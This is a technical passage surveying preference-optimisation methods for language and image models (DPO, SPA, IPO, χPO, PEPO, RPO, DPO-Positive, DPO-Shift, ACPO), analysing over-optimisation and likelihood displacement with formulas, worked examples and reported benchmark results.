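On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. A version of Mistral-7B won 7.6% of these comparisons before preference training, 9.0% after DPO on the 2,000 pairs, and 15.4% after SPA. These win rates adjust for length because the judge tends to favour long answers. When PairRM, an outside reward model, labelled the new pairs instead, the win rate was 11.9%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policy's labels worked better because its judgement changes along with its answers, while a fixed reward model has to label text that is less and less like its training data.

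They also compare SPA with Zephyr-7B-β, which has the same base model, used all of UltraFeedback's labels and reached 11.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because SPA trained on new answers that it generated itself over several rounds.

The regulariser contributed little. SPA still reached 14.4% without the softer targets, so most of the gain came from the additional self-labelled pairs. Some of the apparent improvement also came from longer answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPA raised the unadjusted win rate from 25.4% to 34.8% compared with DPO on the same labelled pairs, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. A policy that slightly favours longer answers will label them as chosen, train on them and favour them more in the next round. Softening the least certain labels cannot stop this if the model labels longer answers as better with high confidence.

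Kim and colleagues also tried SPA with no labelled pairs. They started from the developer's instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used the base model as $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%, a much smaller gain than with the 2,000 labelled pairs, although the starting models differed.

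## Penalties on distance from the reference model

Like SPA's softer targets, penalties on how far the policy has moved from the reference model use only quantities that DPO already computes. Calculating them requires the probabilities that the two models assign to the same output. Any generator that assigns probabilities to its outputs can supply these, whether it produces words, sounds or pieces of an image. The penalties require no extra labels or altered inputs.

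Diffusion models cannot provide these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. These errors are enough for some of the methods below but not for others, so the answer to question (b) varies. The answers to the other three questions are no for every method below.

### Why DPO's KL constraint is weak on finite data

RLHF applies an explicit KL penalty to the answers the policy generates during training. Raheja and Pochhi explain that without this penalty, the optimal policy always gives the single answer with the highest reward, which is known as preference collapse.

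At the usual penalty weights, such as $\beta = 0.1$, even a modest preference for one answer can make the best policy give it almost every time. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the reward difference at 0.405. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 98% of the time.

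DPO's implicit KL constraint works poorly when each pair has only one label, as most do. A single label records a 100% preference for the chosen output, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the log-ratios move less for a given margin, but it doesn't limit how far they can move.

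Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds their explanation of why RLHF is less affected. A reward model trained on many pairs rarely fits each one perfectly, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

A direct remedy is to restore the explicit penalty. HyPO, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on answers that the policy generates during training. Those answers can reveal probability moving to outputs missing from the fixed pairs. They need no labels, but generating them takes time, and DPO was attractive partly because it avoided that step.

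### IPO's target for the margin

Azar and colleagues' own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Instead of a reward, it uses the probability that an output beats a competing one:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed source of competing outputs, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes to be the reference model. IPO's reward is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the reason DPO's reward can overwhelm the KL term and IPO's cannot. In IPO's exact solution, the odds between two outputs differ from the reference model's by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this limit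 is about 22,000, which still allows large changes.

The loss that follows from this objective is a squared error. With $m$ as DPO's margin, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

The target is ½ because each pair is counted in both orders, once with a target of 1 and once, reversed, with a target of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of ½ means the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one have risen about 148-fold.

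At a margin of 2, DPO still increases the margin, with a weight of 0.12, while IPO reduces it. Conservative DPO, from the first section, also has a finite target, but it corrects overshoot only weakly. With a 90% target, its upward weight starts at 0.4, and its downward weight never exceeds 0.1. IPO's downward pull grows in proportion to the overshoot.

IPO also doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, so it can represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The test involved a choice among fixed options instead of text.

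However, the IPO loss still depends only on the margin. Policies A and B from the first section both have an IPO loss of 2.25, although B has made the chosen output 485 million times less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, but not how far either one moves from the reference model.

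Using the same target for every pair causes another problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected output the higher probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, this happens whenever the reference model makes the rejected output more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one. Length alone can create such a gap if the rejected output is much shorter. This may not harm the text a model writes, because generating text doesn't involve choosing between two finished outputs.

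Because the IPO loss needs only log-ratios, a developer could apply it to a diffusion model with the same substitution that Diffusion-DPO makes.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the Bradley-Terry model and change the measure of distance. Write $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an output's probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of $\log z$ over the policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of $z$ itself:

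$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[z]-1\big)$$

The difference is large for rare outputs. If the reference model produces an answer once in a million samples and the policy produces it once in a hundred, $z$ is 10,000. That answer adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 50 to the chi-squared divergence.

Rare outputs should get the heavier penalty because the data contain little information about them. If the pairs come from the reference model, a reward learned from them can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a one-in-a-million answer. That error matters once the policy gives the answer often. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much worse the learned reward can be on the policy's outputs than on the training data, a guarantee that the KL divergence does not give.

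To turn this into a loss, they follow the same route as DPO. Consider any penalty of the form $\beta\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(z)$, where $f$ is a convex function. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged. The quantity $r - \beta f'(z)$ is therefore the same for every output, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + c(x)$$

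The term $c(x)$ cancels within each pair, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. For the KL divergence, $f(z) = z\log z$ and $f'(z) = \log z + 1$, so the method reduces to DPO.

For the chi-squared divergence, $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and $f'(z) = z - 1$. This cannot go below −1, so the formula cannot represent outputs with very low rewards. The best policy gives them a probability of exactly zero, and the equation breaks down. Huang and colleagues solve this by using both penalties together. The derivatives then add up to $z + \log z$, and the logarithm can represent any low reward. In their method, χPO, the margin becomes

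$$m = \beta\big[(z_w+\log z_w)-(z_l+\log z_l)\big]$$

χPO otherwise keeps the DPO loss but caps the margin at twice the largest possible reward. A pair whose margin exceeds the cap no longer affects training.

If $\beta = 0.1$ again and the rejected output keeps its reference probability, DPO must make the chosen output 485 million times as likely as the reference model does to reach a margin of 2. With the new formula, 18 times is enough, because $18 + \log 18$ is about 21, and subtracting 1 for the rejected output leaves the required 20. In an answer of 100 tokens, this means raising each token's probability by about 3% on average, compared with 22% under DPO.

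The protection works in only one direction. If the chosen output keeps its reference probability instead, the rejected one must become 178 million times less likely to produce the same margin, and only the cap stops it from falling further. When $z$ is close to zero, only the logarithm matters and χPO behaves like DPO, so Policy B still has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

χPO does make policy B a less likely result of training. A small change in an output's log-probability changes the margin by $\beta(1+z)$ times that amount. Once the chosen output is ten times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one a tenth as likely, raising the first is ten times as effective as lowering the second. But if both probabilities have already collapsed, this advantage disappears. A term that directly rewards the chosen output's probability, which the next section covers, does not have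 this weakness.

Because χPO uses the raw ratio, it is also better suited to generators that can compute the probability of a finished output than to diffusion models. Diffusion-DPO can estimate the log-ratio of a whole denoising path from one random step, because the log-ratio is a sum over steps. The raw ratio is a product over steps, so a single step gives no comparable estimate.

### What χPO guarantees

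Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among four answers. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, an excellent answer and a bad answer with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, and a poor answer otherwise. If neither the excellent nor the bad answer appears in the data, there is no way to tell them apart, and training may assign the high reward to the bad one. With 10 pairs, the chance that both are missing is about 12%. The table shows what the formulas give in that unlucky case, with $\beta = 0.1$.

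| Answer | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, poor | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| *Average true reward* | | *0.30* | *0.03* | *0.36* |

DPO puts almost all its probability on an answer for which the data give no evidence. The probability of every answer in the data falls, so this is also a case of likelihood displacement. A larger $\beta$ would help here. At $\beta = 0.6$, DPO's average reward is 0.34, close to χPO's. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of $\beta$.

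Their main theorem covers any policy $\pi^*$ that one might want to match. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with $\beta$ set suitably, the trained policy's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. The important quantity is $C$, which is small when the reference model often produces the outputs that $\pi^*$ favours. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the equivalent bound depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even if that policy is undesirable.

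Raheja and Pochhi report that methods trained on fixed pairs, such as DPO and IPO, need data covering every policy, while methods that generate new outputs need data covering only the best one. Huang and colleagues' theorem qualifies this result by showing that the need for broader coverage comes from the losses those fixed-pair methods use, not from fixed data itself.

The right $\beta$ for this guarantee depends on $C$, which developers do not know, and the bound is looser without it. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when the largest reward is 1 and 485 million when it is 10, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results. The theorem also assumes that the reference model generated both outputs in every pair. Many developers instead train on public collections such as UltraFeedback, which contains answers from a range of models, including GPT-4. An answer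 may then be common in the data but rare under the reference model, and χPO would penalise it as though little were known about it.

### PEPO and agreement between models

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop that assumption. Their method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between several policies trained on different data. It has three steps:

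- Divide the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets of equal size.
- Train one policy on each subset, using the DPO loss with a small constant added to the margin. The policies share one frozen model, and each has its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that adds around 1% to the parameters.
- When answering a prompt, give each output the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

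Leaving out a correction that depends on the prompt, the last step is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. Taking the minimum for each answer gives 50%, 5% and 5%, which rescale to 83%, 8% and 8%. Averaging would give 25% to each answer that only one policy favours. If a policy learned to favour an answer because of a quirk in its own subset of the training data, the others are unlikely to favour it too.

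PEPO cannot rescale the minimums directly, because that would require summing over all possible texts. It can instead draw an answer from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the example, it would accept 60% of draws. A faster version takes the minimum for each token as the model generates it, so the sum covers only the vocabulary.

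Barla and colleagues prove a bound like that of Huang and colleagues, in which coverage depends on whatever distribution produced the data. However, the proof treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. The bound grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. χPO's guarantee allows for models that generalise but requires the data's distribution to be known. Barla and colleagues describe combining the two advantages as an open problem.

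The theorem also requires more policies than worked best in practice. With one prompt, 20 possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 32. In an experiment with 20 answers, Barla and colleagues got the best results with three.

Another small experiment tests the assumption about the data. The best of three options makes up 93% of the data but has a probability of only 0.025% under the reference model. χPO penalises this option because the reference model rarely chooses it, and picks a worse one. DPO also fails, because it can overestimate options that seldom appear in the data. PEPO finds the best option once it has enough pairs. When the reference model matches the data, both PEPO and χPO do better than DPO.

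The larger experiments used UltraFeedback and four language models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with the same model's answers from before preference training. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell clearly. PEPO's rose and levelled off, provided it used two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models or three for the trained Llama model. The next table shows each method's best result at any point in training. The last column is for DPO with an added term for the likelihood of the answers in the data.

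| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The differences between PEPO and χPO are larger than the reported standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. However, these errors reflect variation between prompts and not between training runs, because each method was trained only once. Barla and colleagues also tried two, three and four policies for PEPO but kept χPO at its published settings.

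PEPO's curve may also be steady for a simpler reason. Each of its three policies makes only a third as many updates per pass through the data as DPO does, so some of the decline might be delayed rather than prevented. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates would help to separate the effect of fewer updates from that of taking the minimum.

PEPO needs no extra labels, but it makes the finished model slower to use because every token requires a calculation from each policy. The exact method of drawing whole answers is slower still, because the policies agree less as training continues and PEPO rejects more of their answers. This method took about 80 hours to answer the 805 prompts on one A100 graphics processor, while the token-by-token version took about 1.25 hours. Memory is a smaller problem because the policies share most of their weights. The policies can also train in parallel,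 which cut one pass through the data from 3.6 hours to 0.9 with four policies on four processors.

PEPO also outputs a rule for combining several policies instead of a single trained model, so a developer cannot use the output as the starting point for further training. The rule needs token probabilities during generation, which a diffusion model does not have, so PEPO depends even more on the type of generator than DPO does.

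### Dropout, early stopping and weight averaging

Stronger regularisation does not necessarily help when the labels are wrong. In an early test, Gao, Alon and Metzler (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024) trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries and dialogue. They took the correct preferences from a larger model and corrupted a chosen share of them. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, a 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

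Raising $\beta$ did not repair the damage, and for some kinds of noise in the summaries it made the results worse. As with image generators, the penalty holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. Gao and colleagues also tried more *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any of them, but this reduced performance significantly. Removing doubtful pairs worked better for some kinds of noise, but they identified those pairs with the same model that had supplied the correct preferences, a model that a developer with real data would not have.

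These results come from one small model and one loss, and today's language models are far larger. Later DPO runs by Barla and colleagues still over-optimised with 5% dropout and a mild penalty on the size of the weights, although they were not testing dropout.

They did examine early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model from before its performance declines. The usual signal is the loss on preference pairs held out from training. In their DPO runs, the version with the lowest held-out loss did not give the best answers, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates. A developer could stop based on answer quality instead, but a person or an automated judge would have to rate answers throughout training, so early stopping would need labels beyond the preference pairs.

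Weight averaging, another option, mixes the trained policy's parameters with those of the reference model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It needs no labels or output probabilities, so a developer can apply it to a diffusion model as easily as to a language model. However, a small change in parameters can change some outputs a lot and others very little, so $\alpha$ does not limit the change in any particular answer. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Barla and colleagues tested it. Averaging PEPO's adapters would produce the single model that PEPO lacks, but it would not reproduce the minimum that PEPO's guarantee depends on.

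## Keeping the chosen output likely

IPO and χPO can both leave the chosen output far less likely than it was before training. A more direct remedy is to add a loss term that depends on the chosen output's probability, as mDPO's anchor does. Several such terms need neither altered inputs nor extra labels. How well they work depends on why the probability falls.

### How similar outputs cause the fall

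Suppose the chosen answer is "The dog is brown" and the rejected answer is "The cat is brown". An answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, and "The" has the same context in both answers, so it cancels from the margin. DPO raises the probability of "dog" and lowers that of "cat", as intended. It also makes "brown" more likely after "The dog is" and less likely after "The cat is". These two changes can interfere if the model represents the contexts in similar ways, because they then act on much the same parameters.

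The downward push can be stronger than the upward one. The slope of a word's log-probability with respect to its raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability, so the push is weaker for a word that is already likely. If "brown" has a probability of 0.9 after "The dog is" and 0.8 after "The cat is", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. "Brown" then becomes less likely in both answers, but the changes in the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" still widen the margin.

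Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs differing by only a few words cause likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues show that it also happens when the outputs share no words. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely.

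The geometry of the model's last layer explains this. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden state, which is a vector, and each token has a vector $W$ of its own. The dot product of the two is the token's raw score. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

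The table shows this for a made-up three-word vocabulary with fixed word vectors. Each step is in the direction $(2,1)-(2,2) = (0,-1)$.

| Word | Vector | Change in score per step | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 65.3% | 22.5% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 2) | −2 | 15% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Yes | (−2, −1) | +1 | 5% | 30.2% | 76.9% |

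"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never" at every step, so the DPO loss keeps falling. But "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction happens to favour "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that measures this similarity in the model's own hidden states. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, it is

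$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained three models separately on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of words that differed between the two answers did not predict the fall. The score also helps explain the safety failure described in the first section, since over 70% of those training pairs consisted of two refusals.

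The likelihood also falls unevenly within an answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a small number of outlier tokens account for most of the shift in likelihood, and that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. This may partly explain why DPO often improves a model's answers despite likelihood displacement.

### A supervised loss on the chosen output

The simplest remedy is to keep training the model to produce the chosen output while it learns from the comparison:

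$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, and $\eta$ sets its strength. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization, or RPO. (It is unrelated to the RPO in the first section, which uses ratings.)

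They show why the supervised term is needed with an example of three answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO reaches its lowest loss by giving b a probability of zero, whatever probability it gives a. A policy that produces a half the time and c half the time is therefore optimal for DPO, even though c is the worst answer. With the supervised term added, the best policy always produces a.

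Liu and colleagues also show that the term guards against over-optimisation. To avoid high rewards for answers that nobody compared, they look for a reward function that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y_w)\big]$$

The first part measures how badly $r$ fits the pairs. In the second, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value any policy can reach under $r$ once the KL penalty is subtracted. The second part therefore grows when $r$ gives some other answer a much higher reward than the chosen one. Substituting the first section's formula for the reward turns the bracket into $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Because the reference model is fixed, this is the supervised loss plus a constant. The theoretical guarantee resembles χPO's, but Barla and colleagues point out that it requires the data to cover the imitated outputs well.

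DPO's gradient on the chosen output's log-probability has size $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the supervised term's gradient stays at $\eta\beta$. With Liu and colleagues' $\eta = 0.005$, the supervised gradient is 1% of DPO's at the start of training and overtakes it at a margin of about 5.3.

In experiments, RPO kept chosen answers more likely than DPO did, but the measured improvement in the models' outputs was modest. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% of comparisons for a model based on Mistral-7B and in 54% for one based on Gemma-7B. Each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither establishes an improvement. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral-based model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma-based one.

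Filtering the preference pairs can work better than adding a supervised term. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but plain DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. This filter needs no extra labels or outside encoder, but it discards most of the data, and refusal rates fell again when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

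A supervised loss can also replace DPO on the pairs most likely to cause problems. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains on pairs in order from clear to nearly tied and uses only the supervised loss for the last 7,387 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the score on Arena-Hard, another set of test prompts, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using only the supervised loss on half of the pairs gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. The supervised loss helps keep the chosen answer likely but ignores the information in the rejected one. The method also needs a rating for every output to identify the near ties, so the answer to question (d) is yes.

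*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, but keeps the same loss and data. Sharpness-aware methods search for solutions where the loss stays low under small disturbances. This needs no extra labels, and a developer could in principle combine it with any of the losses here.

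### A penalty below the reference probability

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen output becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The maximum is zero as long as the chosen output is at least as likely as before, so the loss is the same as in plain DPO. Below that point, any fall in the chosen output's log-probability reduces the margin by $1+\lambda$ times as much as in DPO. Policy A from the first section therefore keeps its loss of 0.127. With $\lambda = 1$, policy B's effective margin falls from 2 to 0, and its loss rises to 0.693.

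However, the penalty doesn't guarantee a minimum probability for the chosen output. Because it is inside the logistic function, a policy can offset it by making the rejected output even less likely. With log-ratios of −20 for the chosen output and −60 for the rejected one, the margin is 4, the penalty is 2, and the loss is back to 0.127. The supervised loss and mDPO's anchor are separate terms, so lowering the rejected output's probability cannot offset them in this way.

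The same idea applies to diffusion models, with denoising errors in place of probabilities. The PET-scan experiments used such a guard on the chosen candidate, but it worked on only one of the two models.

### Scaling down the rejected reward

Another approach weakens the push against the rejected output. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

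$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - f\,r_l\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs. With $f$ below 1, lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount raises the loss, whereas in plain DPO the loss stays the same. At $f = 0.9$, policy A, the better policy, has a slightly lower loss than policy B (0.146 versus 0.184).

The factor also changes how training treats the words that both answers begin with. In the example of the dog and the cat, the two updates to "The" no longer cancel, because the chosen answer raises its probability at full strength while the rejected answer lowers it at only 90% strength. The remaining 10% acts like supervised training on those shared words.

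Yang and colleagues compare one training step of their method with one of DPO. Their step leaves the chosen output's log-probability higher than DPO's does whenever the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities point in broadly the same direction, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs with Llama-3-8B. However, their method separates the two outputs less. For 81.7% of the pairs, they predict from theory a loss in a smoothed measure of whether the model ranks the pair correctly. A smaller $f$ strengthens both effects, so they recommend values close to 1.

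With a factor of 0.95, the model's perplexity on the chosen answers in held-out data was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and these figures correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 22% and 5%. When Yang and colleagues set the factor to 1.05, which strengthens the push against the rejected answer, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

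Making the chosen answer much more likely did not consistently improve answer quality. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with a factor of 0.9 and 6.44 with 0.95. Qwen2-7B scored 6.88 with DPO, 6.73 with 0.9 and 6.88 with 0.95.

### ACPO's changing coefficient

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of loss but recalculates the factor during training. (They describe DPO-Shift as adding a fixed offset, but it multiplies the reward.) They call their method modality-agnostic but developed it for models that read images and text. They argue that when the chosen answer's probability falls in these models, the words that describe the image become less likely, so the model relies more on what usually appears in text.

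They start with a target for the margin, which grows with the number of tokens in the two outputs:

$$\tau = \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the value that would make the scaled margin equal this target:

$$r_w - \alpha r_l = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{r_w-\tau}{r_l}$$

The loss is then $-\log\sigma(r_w-\hat\alpha r_l)$, where $\hat\alpha$ is $\alpha$ clipped to $[0, 1]$. Training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant in each step, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing $\hat\alpha$.

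If two answers have 100 tokens each and $\delta = 0.1$, the target is 20. A chosen reward of +2 and a rejected reward of −25 give a margin of 27, which is above the target. The coefficient is $(2-20)/(-25) = 0.72$, so the push against the rejected answer is 28% weaker relative to the push towards the chosen one.

Huang and colleagues set both $\delta$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. Because the reward includes $\beta$, the target requires each token's log-probability to rise by 1 on average, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. They explain $\delta = 0.1$ as making the model about 1.1 times as confident in each token, but this leaves out $\beta$.

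The next table shows other cases with the same target of 20. The last column applies the narrower limits of 0.3 and 0.95 that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | $\alpha$ from the formula | $\hat\alpha$ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| +2 | −10 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| +22 | −5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | −0.01 | 2,000 | 0.95 |
| 0 | +0.01 | −2,000 | 0.3 |
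| +1 | +2 | −9.5 | 0.3 |

The first three rows behave as intended, with the push against the rejected output near full strength below the target and weaker above it. The last three rows show a problem at the start of training, when both rewards are zero and a tiny change in the rejected reward determines whether the coefficient takes its highest or lowest value. The paper prevents division by zero, but it discusses the limits only for negative rejected rewards, which it describes as the dominant case.

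A positive rejected reward means that the rejected output has become more likely than under the reference model. Training should lower the output's probability most strongly at this point, but ACPO does so most weakly. With the formula's lower limit of 0, it would not do so at all, and the limit of 0.3 reduces the harm. Until the rejected reward turns negative, training mostly raises the chosen output's probability, as supervised training would. This unintended phase might contribute to the high chosen rewards that Huang and colleagues report.

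The coefficient's effect later in training depends on the length of the answers. When the scaled margin of a 200-token pair reaches its target of 20, the pair's weight in the loss is $\sigma(-20)$, or about two billionths, so lowering the coefficient then hardly matters. Before that point, if the rejected reward is negative, the coefficient is 0.95 and ACPO is the same as DPO-Shift with that factor. For two five-token answers, the target is only 1 and the weight there is still 0.27, so lowering the coefficient does affect training.

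This analysis assumes a separate coefficient for each pair, as the final formula implies, but the paper also describes the coefficient as calculated per batch. A shared coefficient could weaken the push in pairs that are still far from their own targets, so it would have more influence than a per-pair coefficient.

### The tests on InternVL3

Huang and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The table gives scores on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures.

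| | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.80 | 88.48 |
| DPO | 86.85 | 86.89 |
| IPO | 85.57 | 88.71 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 86.87 | 89.00 |
| ACPO | 89.32 | 89.22 |

DPO made both models worse than they were before training, and ACPO made them slightly better. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination tests are statistically significant. The comparison with DPO-Shift is more informative about the changing coefficient, and there ACPO leads by 2.45 points on the smaller model but only 0.22 on the larger one. ACPO's clearest gain was on MM-IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about images. The 14B model scored 0.48 on it before training, 0.50 with DPO and 0.57 with ACPO.

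The rewards during training support part of the explanation. DPO ended with an average reward of about +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones, while ACPO ended with about +10 and −20. ACPO thus kept chosen answers more likely without reducing the margin. But DPO's reward for chosen answers was also positive, so on average they were more likely than under the reference model. That reward had fallen from an earlier peak, but this isn't likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, because the average didn't end below its starting point. The drop in DPO's POPE score may therefore have another cause.

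The ablations don't isolate the two parts of the method. Fixing the coefficient at 1 lowered the 14B model's POPE score to 86.89, but this turns ACPO back into DPO, which also removes the length-based target. The other ablation replaced the length-based target with a fixed one equal to $\beta$. POPE fell to 88.51, and MMBench, a general test of questions about images, fell from 0.830 to 0.808. Since $\beta$ is 0.1, the new target was far lower for almost every pair, so the result may reflect the target's size rather than its dependence on length. A fixed target near the average of the original ones would have separated these effects.

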